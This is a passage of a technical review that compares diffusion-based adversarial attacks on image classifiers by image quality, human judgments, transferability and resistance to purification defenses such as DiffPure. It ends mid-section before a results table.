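No-reference quality scores come from networks that predict how people would rate a picture. They don't use the original, so they can't measure likeness to it. ACA's images averaged 5.54 on one such score, NIMA, compared with 5.15 for the clean photographs. They also beat the clean photographs on the four other scores that Chen and colleagues computed. Chen and colleagues point out that these networks are often trained on collections that include retouched photographs, and suggest that ACA's edits resemble retouching. Photographs that they inverted and regenerated without an attack also scored 5.15 on NIMA, so the improvement came from changing the noise. If the attack does retouch the picture, someone with the original could notice that kind of change.

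Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, ran several attacks on the same photographs. Their own attack uses the step-by-step mathematics of diffusion but no diffusion network, and keeps every pixel within 8/255 of the original. A variant, AdvAD-X, makes changes so small that rounding the picture to ordinary color levels would erase many of them. The table gives their results for attacks on ResNet-50. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is higher when pixel differences are smaller. MUSIQ scores an image's quality without comparing it to the original.

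| Attack | PSNR | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 8/255 | 33.5 | 0.052 | 52.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 14.8 | 0.305 | 49.1 |
| ACA | 18.0 | 0.338 | 55.5 |
| DiffAttack | 22.6 | 0.113 | 55.7 |
| AdvAD | 51.8 | 0.0005 | 56.4 |
| AdvAD-X | 63.6 | 0.0001 | 56.6 |

AdvAD-X's images are nearly identical to the originals, so clean photographs should score about 56.6 on MUSIQ here. ACA's images score slightly lower than that, but on the version of MUSIQ used in the ACA paper they scored higher than clean photographs, at 56.1 against 52.7. ACA's images are probably about as attractive as the photographs, but whether they are better depends on the measure.

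DiffAttack's PSNR corresponds to a typical error of about 19 color levels out of 255, and ACA's to about 32. Stable Diffusion's older autoencoder alone caused an error of about 17 levels on small photographs, so much of DiffAttack's pixel difference may come from the autoencoder rather than the attack.

LPIPS compares each picture with its own original, so it comes closer to measuring likeness. In the 2026 rerun for the *IDATA* paper, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA scored 0.378, DiffAttack 0.137 and IDATA 0.133. Li and colleagues also found a large gap between ACA and DiffAttack, so ACA probably changes photographs more than DiffAttack does. IDATA's tiny lead over DiffAttack is weaker evidence, because IDATA minimizes LPIPS during its search.

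Attacks with similar LPIPS values can change images in different ways. In the same rerun, DI-FGSM, a pixel attack, had an LPIPS of 0.143, close to DiffAttack's. But its FID was 85.3, compared with 62.6 for DiffAttack, and *IDATA* reports noise in the pixel attacks' images. A low LPIPS also doesn't prove that an image still shows its original class.

Pan and colleagues added a score meant to capture similarity in meaning. They ran the original and attacked images through CLIP's image encoder and measured how closely the two outputs agreed, with 1 for a perfect match.

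| Attack | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | 0.890 | 0.136 | 20.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.885 | 0.319 | 14.4 |
| ACA | 0.744 | 0.597 | 11.0 |

SCA probably keeps image content better than ACA, but by less than Pan and colleagues reported. Their LPIPS for ACA is far above the 0.34 to 0.38 that other teams measured, and their PSNR for it is 7 decibels below Li and colleagues' figure. Even at an LPIPS of 0.34, ACA's images would be much further from the originals than SCA's.

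Natural Color Fool scores almost the same as SCA on CLIP similarity, although it recolors the picture heavily. This suggests that color changes have little effect on the score when the objects stay the same, which is desirable in a measure of meaning. But CLIP is also a neural network, and an image that fools many unseen classifiers may fool CLIP too. A low similarity can therefore mean that the content changed or that the attack also worked on CLIP.

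Structural similarity (SSIM) is even harder to compare between papers. For Natural Color Fool with ResNet-50 as surrogate, Li and colleagues measured 0.64 and Jiang and colleagues 0.83, although the score should depend only on the two sets of pictures being compared. Jiang and colleagues concede that numbers can't fully measure visual consistency, and judge from sample pictures that ACA disrupts the structure of the original while APA makes subtle changes, mainly in the background.

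### When the subject changes

Chen and colleagues published some of ACA's failures, in which the main subject of the picture has changed. They describe the change as a slight modification and suspect that poor captions from BLIP-2 cause it. They don't report how often it happens.

Pan and colleagues found more cases of changed content. One photograph shows a woman sitting in a sled and a man standing beside her, and in the attacked version the woman is gone. In another attacked image, an object has an impossible structure. In the photograph of a coffee cup, ACA changed the cup's shape and most of its surroundings.

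These pictures are failures in different senses. The coffee picture still shows a cup of coffee, and the sled picture still shows a sled, though its rider is gone. If the label was "sled", the attack kept the class, so a classifier that no longer recognizes the sled has made a real mistake. Both pictures fail by SCA's stricter standard.

SCA's trial on the coffee photograph gives the caption explanation some support, since a longer caption kept more of the scene. But DiffAttack and IDATA prompt the model with only the class name, and their images stay much closer to the originals than ACA's do. Both attacks also use shallower inversions and much weaker guidance. A poor caption probably does most harm in an attack like ACA, which starts again from pure noise and relies on strong guidance from the text. Using the class name also ensures that the prompt mentions the labeled object, which an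 automatic caption may leave out.

### Critiques from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues argue that diffusion models are too unpredictable for this task. They write that some of the resulting images inevitably have unnatural textures or changed meaning, especially when the photograph is complex. In their sample pictures, ACA and DiffAttack make acceptable changes to an image with one clear object but leave obvious artifacts in a busier one.

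They accept that unrestricted attacks should score poorly on likeness, but say that images with poor scores on every quality measure are usually damaged. By that rule, their table counts against Natural Color Fool more than against the diffusion attacks. ACA and DiffAttack score poorly on pixel distance and LPIPS but well on MUSIQ, where they beat ordinary projected gradient descent by more than three points. The sample pictures are therefore better evidence for the critique, but they don't show how common the damage is.

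*IDATA* describes images from DiffAttack, ACA, DiffAdvMAP and VENOM as natural overall but too sharp, and gives a steamed bun as an example.

In *ObjectAdv*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) go further and attribute the high transfer of earlier attacks mainly to "unreasonable visual distortions". They attacked the standard 1,000 photographs using ResNet-50, then counted successes again after discarding images that failed a quality threshold. The two thresholds were a PSNR above 22 and an FID below 45. Their published averages include ResNet-50 itself, so the averages below cover only the five unseen classifiers.

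| Attack | All images | PSNR above 22 | FID below 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 47.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| ACA | 58.7% | 6.7% | 43.8% |
| DiffAttack | 62.0% | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| ObjectAdv | 45.3% | 40.8% | 45.3% |

The drops in attack success are large, but the two thresholds exclude different images. The PSNR threshold removes nearly all of ACA's successes and about half of DiffAttack's, while the FID threshold keeps most of ACA's and removes more of DiffAttack's, so they can't both be reliable tests for distortion. Any strong recoloring also lowers PSNR, whether or not it looks natural. FID isn't defined for a single image, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they used it to select images.

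The percentages seem to count a discarded image as a failed attack. Under the PSNR threshold, DiffAttack's success on ResNet-50 itself drops from 96.3% to 54.2%. Its average PSNR was 22.7, so one would expect roughly half its images to pass, which fits the drop. Most of the fall in the table therefore reflects how many images Zhao and colleagues discarded.

A better test of their explanation is whether the images that pass the PSNR threshold transfer less well than the full set. A rough measure of transfer is success on unseen classifiers divided by success on ResNet-50. For DiffAttack, this ratio is 0.64 over all images and 0.61 over those that pass. For ACA, it falls from 0.65 to 0.54, but only about an eighth of ACA's images both pass and fool ResNet-50. If distortion were the main cause of transfer, DiffAttack's cleaner images should have transferred much less well than they did.

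ObjectAdv is a diffusion attack that inverts the photograph and changes only the labeled object. It uses the cross-attention maps to find the object, much as DiffAttack's masking option does, and smooths the edge between the altered object and the untouched background. Its images are very close to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.053 and an SSIM of 0.914.

Those scores don't guarantee that the object keeps its true class, and ObjectAdv puts the class at some risk. In the late denoising steps, it replaces the true class name in the prompt with that of a closely related category, chosen with ChatGPT-4. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Using "cockatoo" in the prompt throughout deformed the bird, and using "lorikeet" throughout made the attack ineffective, so they switched from "lorikeet" to "cockatoo" partway through. This could change the bird's species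 while leaving nearly every pixel outside the bird unchanged.

### The case for visible changes

Defenders of these attacks can answer that the attacks are meant to make visible but natural changes. Chen and colleagues, who developed ACA, argue that such changes make an attack more relevant in practice than small bounded noise does. They add that people often notice the noise anyway. Someone checking an uploaded picture normally has no original to compare it with, so a different sky doesn't reveal the attack.

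Making the change invisible also makes the attack transfer less well to other models. AdvAD's default images, made on ResNet-50, fooled MobileNet-v2 18.3% of the time, Inception-v3 22.6% and VGG-19 15.1%. In the *IDATA* paper, the same three architectures misclassified 13.1%, 19.5% and 11.3% of clean photographs. If the versions Li and colleagues tested had similar error rates, AdvAD's images hardly transferred.

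This is a good reason to discount poor LPIPS and PSNR scores, since an attack meant to change the picture should score worse on both, but it doesn't excuse changing the picture's subject. It is also hard to reconcile with the ACA paper, which still defines its goal as an "imperceptible" perturbation.

### What people have judged

Human judgments are the most direct evidence for all three claims, but they are scarce. *SCOOTER* reviews the literature and finds that many papers on unrestricted attacks either don't evaluate image quality or rely on automatic scores that predict human perception poorly. It lists the DiffAttack and ACA papers among those that use only automatic scores.

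One study collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 participants. After passing a color-blindness test and showing that they understood the task, participants rated how modified each picture looked. The researchers allowed a difference of 0.2 in average rating between attacked and real images. All six attacks, three based on color and three on diffusion models, failed to produce images that people accepted as unmodified. GPT-4o consistently flagged images from only four of the six, so it can't yet replace human raters.

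This is the strongest evidence against the claim that images made by diffusion attacks look unmodified. It doesn't show whether the images keep their class, because participants judged whether images had been modified and did not name what they saw.

Results for older attacks had been more favorable. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) showed 598 online workers an attacked image and its original together for three seconds and asked them to pick the realistic one. They chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time for cAdv, which changes colors, and 43.3% for tAdv, which changes textures. If workers could not tell the images apart, the expected rate would be 50%. The paper concludes that workers had a hard time telling them apart, but with at least 6,000 judgments per attack, even 47.6% probably differs from chance. Three seconds is also a short time to find a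 flaw.

Only a few studies asked people to label the images. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labeled each of 4,800 images made with a GAN, and the majority chose the correct class for 99.2% of them. The rate was 99.7% when the attack changed fine noise and 98.7% when it changed the picture's style, which made a few images unrecognizable. The result is encouraging, but the study used only 12 classes, ten of them types of scene, while ImageNet has 1,000, many of which are hard to tell apart. People agree less about images made from scratch. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), all five annotators chose the same label for only about half of them.

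The papers that introduced ACA, SCA, APA and IDATA don't report testing whether people would still give the adversarial images their original labels, so the share of successful attacks for which this is true is unknown.

### A test that would settle it

Such a test would not be difficult. Researchers would show people one attacked image at a time, without the original, and ask what is in it. Few people know all of ImageNet's class names, so each image would need a short list of answers containing the true class, the classifier's wrong answer and a few similar classes. The list should also include "both" and "none of these", because an edit may add a second object or leave nothing recognizable.

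The same people would have to label three sets of control images. Clean photographs would show how often people disagree with ImageNet's labels. Photographs inverted and regenerated without an attack would show what the diffusion model changes by itself. A third set, with random changes to the noise as large as the attacker's, would show whether searching for a classifier's mistake changes the subject more often than random changes do.

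With all 1,000 photographs and several raters for each, a share of kept labels near 90% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Researchers could then correct the success rates by removing the images that lost their class. In its own paper, ACA fooled unseen classifiers on 59.5% of images made with ResNet-50. If 10% of its images had lost their class and all of those had counted as successes, the corrected rate would be 55%. If 30% had lost their class, on the same assumption, it would be 42%, about the same as Natural Color Fool's uncorrected 41.9%.

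For bird species and dog breeds, the raters would have to be able to tell them apart, because an untrained viewer would accept almost any small brown bird as a sparrow.

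## Whether the diffusion model makes the attacks transfer

Even when a diffusion attack keeps an image's class and fools unseen classifiers, the diffusion model may contribute little to that success. Diffusion attacks also differ from older pixel attacks in other ways, including the optimizer, the number of rounds and how much the image may change.

Chen et al. give two explanations for why DiffAttack transfers. They think the high-frequency noise in pixel attacks is fitted to the surrogate classifier, and that denoising removes it and leaves broader changes that also affect other classifiers. They also suggest that Stable Diffusion acts as a second recognizer, so an image that fools it may fool other models too. The ACA paper instead attributes transfer to keeping images near the manifold of natural images. A simpler possibility is that these attacks change the image more, which helps most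 attacks transfer.

A fair test must therefore hold the size of the change constant. Li and colleagues consider transfer comparable only between attacks with similar perturbation budgets, so they left unrestricted attacks out of their transfer tests. Few papers on diffusion attacks control perturbation size as strictly.

### Removing the diffusion model from DiffAttack

The most direct evidence is an ablation in the DiffAttack paper, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model and changed the pixels directly, for the same number of rounds and by at most 16 of 255 color levels. They compared this attack with DiffAttack without its transfer loss, the term that spreads the cross-attention away from the labeled object.

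The table gives unseen classifiers' accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The older convolutional networks are ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2. The last three rows come from the paper's main comparison, in which the two standard pixel attacks ran for 10 rounds instead of 30.

| Attack | All ten unseen classifiers | Older convolutional networks | Four transformers | FID |
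|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no diffusion model | 74.5% | 59.9% | 86.6% | 69.2 |
| DiffAttack without transfer loss | 66.5% | 59.1% | 74.2% | 61.6 |
| Full DiffAttack | 65.4% | 56.8% | 73.3% | 62.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 60.6% | 37.9% | 76.6% | 80.5 |
| TI-FGSM | 80.5% | 70.9% | 89.4% | 62.8 |

The diffusion model lowers average accuracy by 8 points and also improves FID. The drop in accuracy is about 12 points on transformers, 8 to 10 points on a modern convolutional network and two MLP-Mixers, and less than one point on the older convolutional networks, which are the most like the surrogate. So the diffusion model seems to help the attacks transfer mainly when the target is built differently from the surrogate.

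The text prompt accounts for 3.5 points of that 8-point gain, since DiffAttack without a prompt left accuracy at 70.0%. Chen and colleagues think the prompt directs the attack toward the object. The prompt may also help by making the changes bigger, since they suspect stronger guidance improves transfer by changing the latent more.

The pixel attack in this ablation is also a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues describe it as similar to I-FGSM, a basic method that repeats small steps along the sign of the gradient. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many pixel attacks under identical settings, with a limit of 16 color levels and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM fooled seven unseen classifiers only 19.6% of the time on average, less often than its single-step predecessor, FGSM, at 28.5%. Adding momentum, as MI-FGSM does,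 raised the rate to 34.3%. VMI-FGSM, which also corrects each gradient using the gradients of nearby images, reached 54.6%, and a newer method called GRA reached 71.7%. A better search can therefore greatly improve transfer at the same pixel limit, without any generative model.

The same thing happens in the DiffAttack paper. MI-FGSM lowered accuracy by 13.9 points more than the plain pixel attack did, while the diffusion model's improvement was 8 points. MI-FGSM's FID was much worse, though, and its improvement was largest on the older convolutional networks. On transformers, DiffAttack without the transfer loss still did slightly better than MI-FGSM.

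Momentum may account for some of the diffusion model's apparent benefit. DiffAttack's optimizer, AdamW, averages past gradients, while I-FGSM uses only the current one. If the pixel attack in the ablation also used only the current gradient, the two versions differed in their optimizer as well as in whether they used the diffusion model.

### Is Stable Diffusion a second recognizer?

DiffAttack's transfer loss, which is meant to exploit Stable Diffusion's ability to recognize objects, lowers average accuracy by only 1.1 points. That change is too small to show that fooling the diffusion model helps.

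Chen and colleagues tried a more explicit version with VGG-19 as the surrogate. They replaced the transfer loss with an attack on CLIP, used as a classifier, and kept the attack on VGG-19. Unseen classifiers were 37.3% accurate on the resulting images, compared with 38.2% under the ordinary DiffAttack. Transfer to ViT-B and the two DeiT models improved by 5 to 7 points, but transfer to ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2 worsened by about the same amount.

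The team believes the transfer loss plays much the same role as CLIP without using extra memory. Adding CLIP to the pixel attack S²I-FGSM improved its transfer, lowering accuracy from 49.0% to 41.4%. DiffAttack gained less from CLIP, which fits the team's interpretation if Stable Diffusion already supplies what CLIP adds. However, CLIP did not help Natural Color Fool and made PI-FGSM slightly worse, so its value depends on the attack. The experiment also lacks a run from VGG-19 with neither CLIP nor the transfer loss, so the similar scores could mean that both help or that neither does.

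Adding a second ImageNet classifier as a surrogate made a much bigger difference than adding the transfer loss. The team attacked VGG-19 together with a second surrogate, without the transfer loss, and measured accuracy on the remaining models. Adding ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 27.1%, Swin-B from 37.8% to 27.6%, and Mixer-L from 38.2% to 34.1%. If the transfer loss does turn Stable Diffusion into an extra surrogate, it is a far weaker one than any of these classifiers.

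Chen and colleagues tried to mislead the diffusion model more forcefully in the trial that steered DiffAttack toward the surrogate's runner-up classes. They also lowered the cross-attention for the top class and raised it for the runners-up, but transfer got worse. They blame the narrower search caused by aiming at particular classes. That explanation is plausible, so little can be concluded from the trial about the effect of the attention change alone.

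Collins and colleagues argue that attacks guided only by a surrogate's gradient transfer poorly because that gradient depends on features specific to the surrogate. Their method, NatADiff, therefore prompts the generator to draw features of a second class, which any classifier might detect. This could explain part of its strong transfer, although its images may be harder to classify even before the attack.

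### Does denoising help by removing fine noise?

If high-frequency noise stops pixel attacks from transferring, removing it should help. TI-FGSM comes close to testing this because it blurs each gradient before using it. In the table above, it left unseen classifiers with 80.5% accuracy, so it transferred worse than the unblurred pixel attack. Its FID was almost the same as DiffAttack's, yet unseen classifiers were about 15 points more accurate on its images. Blurring a gradient is much cruder than denoising an image, and TI-FGSM ran for fewer rounds, but a smooth change isn't enough for good transfer.

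Jiang and colleagues provide a second test with DiffPGD-MI, which perturbs the pixels and then passes the image through a diffusion model. If filtering explained transfer to transformers, this attack should also transfer well to them, but it did much less well than ACA. They attribute ACA's better transfer between architectures to optimizing the latent. But ACA also changes images heavily, and they didn't compare the two attacks at equal distortion.

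Neither test supports filtering as the main cause. Searching in the latent space may matter more, because it lets the attacker change shapes and textures that pixel attacks rarely alter.

### Transfer at similar distortion

DiffAttack's structure controls limit how much an image changes, so removing them gives a rough test of how the size of the change affects transfer. Chen and colleagues removed them, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, and compared the result with two combinations of pixel attacks. The first adds momentum to S²I-FGSM, and the second adds both momentum and random resizing. In the table, the older convolutional networks are ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.

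| Attack | All ten unseen classifiers | Older convolutional networks | Four transformers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM + momentum | 31.4% | 8.1% | 48.1% | 100.0 |
| S²I-FGSM + momentum + resizing | 26.2% | 5.0% | 41.4% | 104.5 |
| DiffAttack | 38.2% | 23.4% | 47.7% | 63.9 |
| DiffAttack without structure controls | 25.5% | 18.4% | 31.2% | 96.2 |

Perturbation size clearly matters within a single attack. Removing the controls from DiffAttack lowered accuracy by a further 12.7 points, a larger drop than the diffusion model contributed in the Inception-v3 ablation.

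The best pixel combination and the uncontrolled DiffAttack nearly tie overall, but the pixel combination does much better on older convolutional networks, while DiffAttack leads by 10 points on transformers. This pattern, which also appeared in the first ablation, is the best evidence that the diffusion model contributes something besides larger changes. However, the choice of pixel attack affects the overall result. The version without resizing has the closest FID to the uncontrolled DiffAttack and trails it by 5.9 points.

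FID is also a poor way to match adversarial images. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, points out that FID uses features from an Inception network, so an image that fools this network can raise the FID without looking any more distorted. Inception-v3 had only 9.2% accuracy on the images from the best pixel combination, compared with 19.9% on those from the uncontrolled DiffAttack, so some of the pixel attack's higher FID may just reflect its success. Zheng has similar doubts about LPIPS, which also uses a neural network.

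LPIPS at least compares each image with its own original, and two attacks in the DiffAttack paper have fairly similar LPIPS scores. Across the paper's nine surrogates, the average was 0.153 for S²I-FGSM and 0.143 for DiffAttack. Accuracy was an average of 2.4 points lower under DiffAttack than under S²I-FGSM. Nearly all of that advantage came from two surrogates, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2, where it was 10 points or more. With the other seven, the differences ranged from 2.4 points in DiffAttack's favor to 5.5 points against it, and they roughly cancel out.

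A large change doesn't guarantee transfer either. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, PI-FGSM and Natural Color Fool both transferred less well than DiffAttack, even though their LPIPS values were 0.356 and 0.383 and DiffAttack's was 0.137. The size of the change explains a good deal of the difference between versions of the same attack, but much less of the difference between kinds of attack.

### Attacking only the autoencoder's latent

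Some researchers don't use the denoiser. They encode the photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, change the clean latent, and decode it, without inversion, noise or a prompt. If such an attack transfers as well as DiffAttack, the denoiser can't be essential to transfer.

Zheng proposed this in May 2023, the same month DiffAttack appeared. *Latent Magic* decodes the latent, computes the surrogate's cross-entropy, and moves the latent along the gradient, repeating this 30 times. Zheng considered DiffAttack's denoising too strong, and showed an image in which DiffAttack's default settings had completely changed a vegetable and erased a watermark.

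The table compares the average accuracy of three unseen classifiers under *Latent Magic* and under projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each color value by up to 10 levels. These averages exclude the surrogate, which Zheng's published averages include.

| Surrogate | PGD on pixels | Latent Magic |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 53.3% | 39.9% |
| FocalNet | 56.8% | 41.0% |
| ViT-B | 75.1% | 67.0% |

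In *Latent Magic*, perturbing the autoencoder's latent alone gives an advantage of 8 to 16 points over PGD, a basic pixel attack. But only PGD had a pixel limit. With ViT-B as the surrogate, even single-step FGSM did better than both, leaving 62.7% accuracy.

Zheng tried to correct for distortion with a new score, which compares the loss of accuracy with the loss of structural similarity (SSIM). *Latent Magic* scored about 7 to 10 times as high as PGD. But Zheng measured *Latent Magic*'s SSIM loss from the autoencoder's reconstruction and PGD's from the original photograph, so *Latent Magic*'s score leaves out the damage done by encoding and decoding. Zheng accepts that the comparison isn't fair.

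A much stronger version arrived in March 2026. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, introduced LTA, which updates the latent for 150 steps with the Adam optimizer. At each step, LTA decodes the latent $z$ to an image $x'$ and makes four copies with random resizing, interpolation and cropping. With $t_k$ for these transformations, $\epsilon$ for a limit of 16 color levels and $n$ for the number of color values, the attacker minimizes

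$$L = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} J\big(G(t_k(x')), y\big) + \frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|x'_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\, 0\big)$$

The first term averages the surrogate's loss over the copies, so the attack can't rely on one way of resizing the picture. The second term penalizes changes beyond the limit. Every ten steps, LTA also blurs the accumulated change to the latent.

The penalty is so weak that LTA is, in practice, an unrestricted attack. If every color value went 10 levels over the limit, the penalty would add only about 0.4 to $L$. Changing the limit from 4 to 32 levels barely affected success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA's images have a PSNR of 22.3 decibels, whereas keeping every change within 16 levels would guarantee at least 24.

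Shaar and colleagues tested it on convolutional networks and transformers. Their averages also include the surrogate. Success on the eight unseen classifiers alone was as follows.

| Surrogate | LTA | Best pixel attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 82.2% (BFA) | 45.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 91.5% | 89.4% (P2FA) | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 98.3% | 76.7% (ILPD) | 61.8% |

The three pixel attacks disrupt the surrogate's internal features. They date from 2023 to 2025, so they are much harder to beat than the baselines in the DiffAttack paper. Their results also weaken the claim that an attack needs a diffusion model to transfer to transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, BFA fooled the four transformers 72.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.9% for DiffAttack and 86.5% for LTA.

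Shaar and colleagues found that DiffAttack's images made with ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and ViT-B an average of 42.6% of the time. This is well below other measurements of DiffAttack, including the 65.8% its own paper reports for the same three architectures. The two papers may have used different photographs and model weights. LTA's 81.9% is higher than either figure.

The attacks also change images by very different amounts. When made on ResNet-50, LTA's images had an LPIPS of 0.235 and DiffAttack's 0.124. Encoding and decoding a photograph without attacking it gave 0.118 at LTA's resolution, so most of DiffAttack's LPIPS may come from the autoencoder. In a small study, eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They called clean photographs original 91.5% of the time, DiffAttack's images 57.0% and LTA's 19.0%. The figure for the pixel attack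 GI-FGSM was 19.2%, so LTA was about as easy to spot.

P2FA is a closer match for LTA in LPIPS, at 0.232. LTA led P2FA by 7.4 points on the eight unseen classifiers, but P2FA changed the pixels less, with a PSNR of 26.9 decibels.

LTA's ablation shows how strongly its success depends on distortion. These averages include ResNet-50, the surrogate.

| Version of LTA | Average success | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
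| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 0.118 |
| Optimize the latent | 96.8% | 0.369 |
| Add random transformations | 98.1% | 0.387 |
| Optimize the latent, with blurring | 82.0% | 0.204 |
| Full LTA | 89.9% | 0.235 |

Reconstruction errors alone fool few classifiers. Optimizing the latent does nearly all the work, and the denoiser plays no part in it.

Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to low frequencies. LTA's changes were more concentrated at low frequencies than those of every baseline, which at least shows that an attack can make smooth changes without a denoiser. But blurring the change to the latent cut success by almost 15 points, even though it removes more of the high frequencies. The blur also made the change smaller, so the ablation can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of size. *IDATA*'s low-frequency limit had the same problem.

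LTA shows that strong transfer is possible without a denoiser, but it distorts images enough for people to notice easily. DiffAttack's denoiser may still help an attacker find changes that look natural. A simple way to compare the two would be to stop LTA early, when its LPIPS reaches DiffAttack's level. Shaar and colleagues tested only 50 to 200 steps and did not report a run that stayed that close to the original photograph.

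Leaving out the denoiser also saves time. On a V100 processor, LTA took 38 seconds per image and DiffAttack took 68, even though LTA ran five times as many rounds. GI-FGSM took half a second per image.

### Comparing the diffusion attacks with one another

If the details of the diffusion process mattered much, attacks that use it differently should transfer differently. *IDATA* (2026) compares several such attacks. The table gives attack success on ten unseen classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. *IDATA* doesn't include S²I-FGSM, so that row comes from the DiffAttack paper, which used the same ten architectures.

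| Attack | Average success | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 40.5% | 85.3 | 0.143 |
| VENOM | 55.6% | 80.2 | 0.169 |
| S²I-FGSM | 59.1% | 79.8 | 0.157 |
| ACA | 60.5% | 76.6 | 0.378 |
| DiffAttack | 60.9% | 62.6 | 0.137 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9% | 60.2 | 0.136 |
| IDATA | 62.7% | 59.8 | 0.133 |

The transfer rates of ACA, DiffAttack and IDATA are within 2.2 points of one another, and these gaps are too small to rank the methods on 1,000 photographs. ACA transfers no better than DiffAttack, although it inverts the image all the way to pure noise rather than a quarter of the way and has almost three times the LPIPS.

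All of these rates include images that the classifiers already got wrong. The paper gives an average clean error of 10.6% over all eleven classifiers, or 11.0% without ResNet-50. *SCOOTER* excludes such images from its definition of an adversarial example, because an attacker could otherwise claim success by leaving the photograph unchanged. If the attacks corrected none of these errors, their success on the remaining images would be lower but in the same order, at about 56% for ACA and DiffAttack and 58% for IDATA.

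The *IDATA* paper's omission of S²I-FGSM matters more. That pixel attack trails DiffAttack by 1.8 points and IDATA by 3.6, while DI-FGSM, a pixel attack the paper includes, trails IDATA by 22. Readers who see only the weaker pixel attacks would greatly overestimate how much the diffusion model improves transfer.

The DiffAttack row isn't independent evidence either. All ten of its success rates on unseen classifiers equal 100 minus the accuracies that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, and the FID and LPIPS are identical, so the numbers were probably copied. HAM's developers reran DiffAttack and got 60.4%, which is better evidence that its result holds up.

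The two papers disagree more seriously about PI-FGSM, a pixel attack from 2020. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, *IDATA* reports an average success rate for it of 32.6% on the ten unseen classifiers, while the DiffAttack paper's accuracies imply 41.6%. For VGG-19 alone, the two figures are 42.6% and 77.6%, even though both papers report the same FID of 92.5. The IDATA attack reached 37.6% on the same ten classifiers, which is above *IDATA*'s figure for PI-FGSM but below the DiffAttack paper's.

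Results from newer pixel attacks further weaken the case that the diffusion model makes the attacks transfer. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shares three target architectures with the *IDATA* paper and also uses the ImageNet-Compatible photographs, resized to 224 × 224. Using images crafted on ResNet-50, the pixel attack GRA fooled MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and ViT on an average of 70.6% of images, compared with 68.5% for IDATA, 66.0% for ACA and 65.8% for DiffAttack. The two papers may have used different model weights, so a gap of a few points means little. On ViT alone, GRA did worse, at 46.3%, than the three diffusion attacks, which ranged from 51.2% to 57.0%.

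Wang and colleagues warn that unfair comparisons are common in research on transfer, and that some published methods fail to beat established baselines under equal conditions. Their benchmark covers pixel attacks, and nobody has yet compared the main inversion attacks with the best pixel attacks at matched distortion.

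## Whether purification and adversarial training stop these attacks

The transfer results so far are for undefended classifiers. A defender can purify each image before classifying it, or train the classifier on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. The DiffAttack, ACA, APA and IDATA papers all report that their attacks get past both kinds of defense.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

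All four teams tested their attacks against DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. The defender adds noise to the suspicious image up to a chosen level $t^*$, as in diffusion training. The defender then runs a pretrained diffusion model from $t^*$ back to zero, adding a little fresh noise at each step, and gives the result to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

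Purification must add enough noise to remove the attack without erasing the object. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as noise is added. They also prove that the purified image can differ from the clean one by at most the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise level $t^*$. On ImageNet, with $t^*$ set to 0.15 (1 is pure noise), a purified ResNet-50 had 40.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel attacks, with changes of up to 4 color levels. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison had 37.9%.

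These proofs give only a weak guarantee against an inversion attack. DiffAttack and ACA change many pixels by far more than 4 color levels, so the limit on the remaining error is already loose before DiffPure adds any noise. Nie and colleagues also concede that diffusion models are sensitive to color and that DiffPure can't defend against color-related corruptions.

### Why a denoised image might survive another pass

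Chen and colleagues, who developed DiffAttack, expect their images to survive purification because the attack's own denoising has already acted as a purifier.

That denoising is probably an easier test than DiffPure, though, because DDIM adds no fresh noise. When Nie and colleagues made DiffPure's denoising deterministic, its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. This suggests that deterministic denoising is a weaker defense, but the attackers could compute gradients through the purifier, so the experiment doesn't measure how many finished DiffAttack images would survive.

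Whether an adversarial change survives purification may depend more on how coarse it is than on how it was made. At $t^* = 0.15$, with the usual noise schedule, DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of about 66 color levels relative to the image. A fine pattern of 16 levels is lost in that noise, and a denoiser trained on photographs is unlikely to restore it. But if the attacker brightens a whole patch of 16 × 16 pixels by 16 levels, averaging over the patch's 256 pixels reduces the noise to about 4 levels, so the brighter patch is still clearly visible and the denoiser will tend to keep it. If this explanation is right, any attack that makes large, coarse changes should survive, whether or not it uses a diffusion model.

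### DiffAttack under DiffPure

Chen and colleagues made adversarial images with Inception-v3, then classified them with the same network, with and without first purifying them with DiffPure. The network's accuracy on clean photographs was 80.5%. The last column below shows the accuracy DiffPure restored divided by the accuracy the attack had removed.

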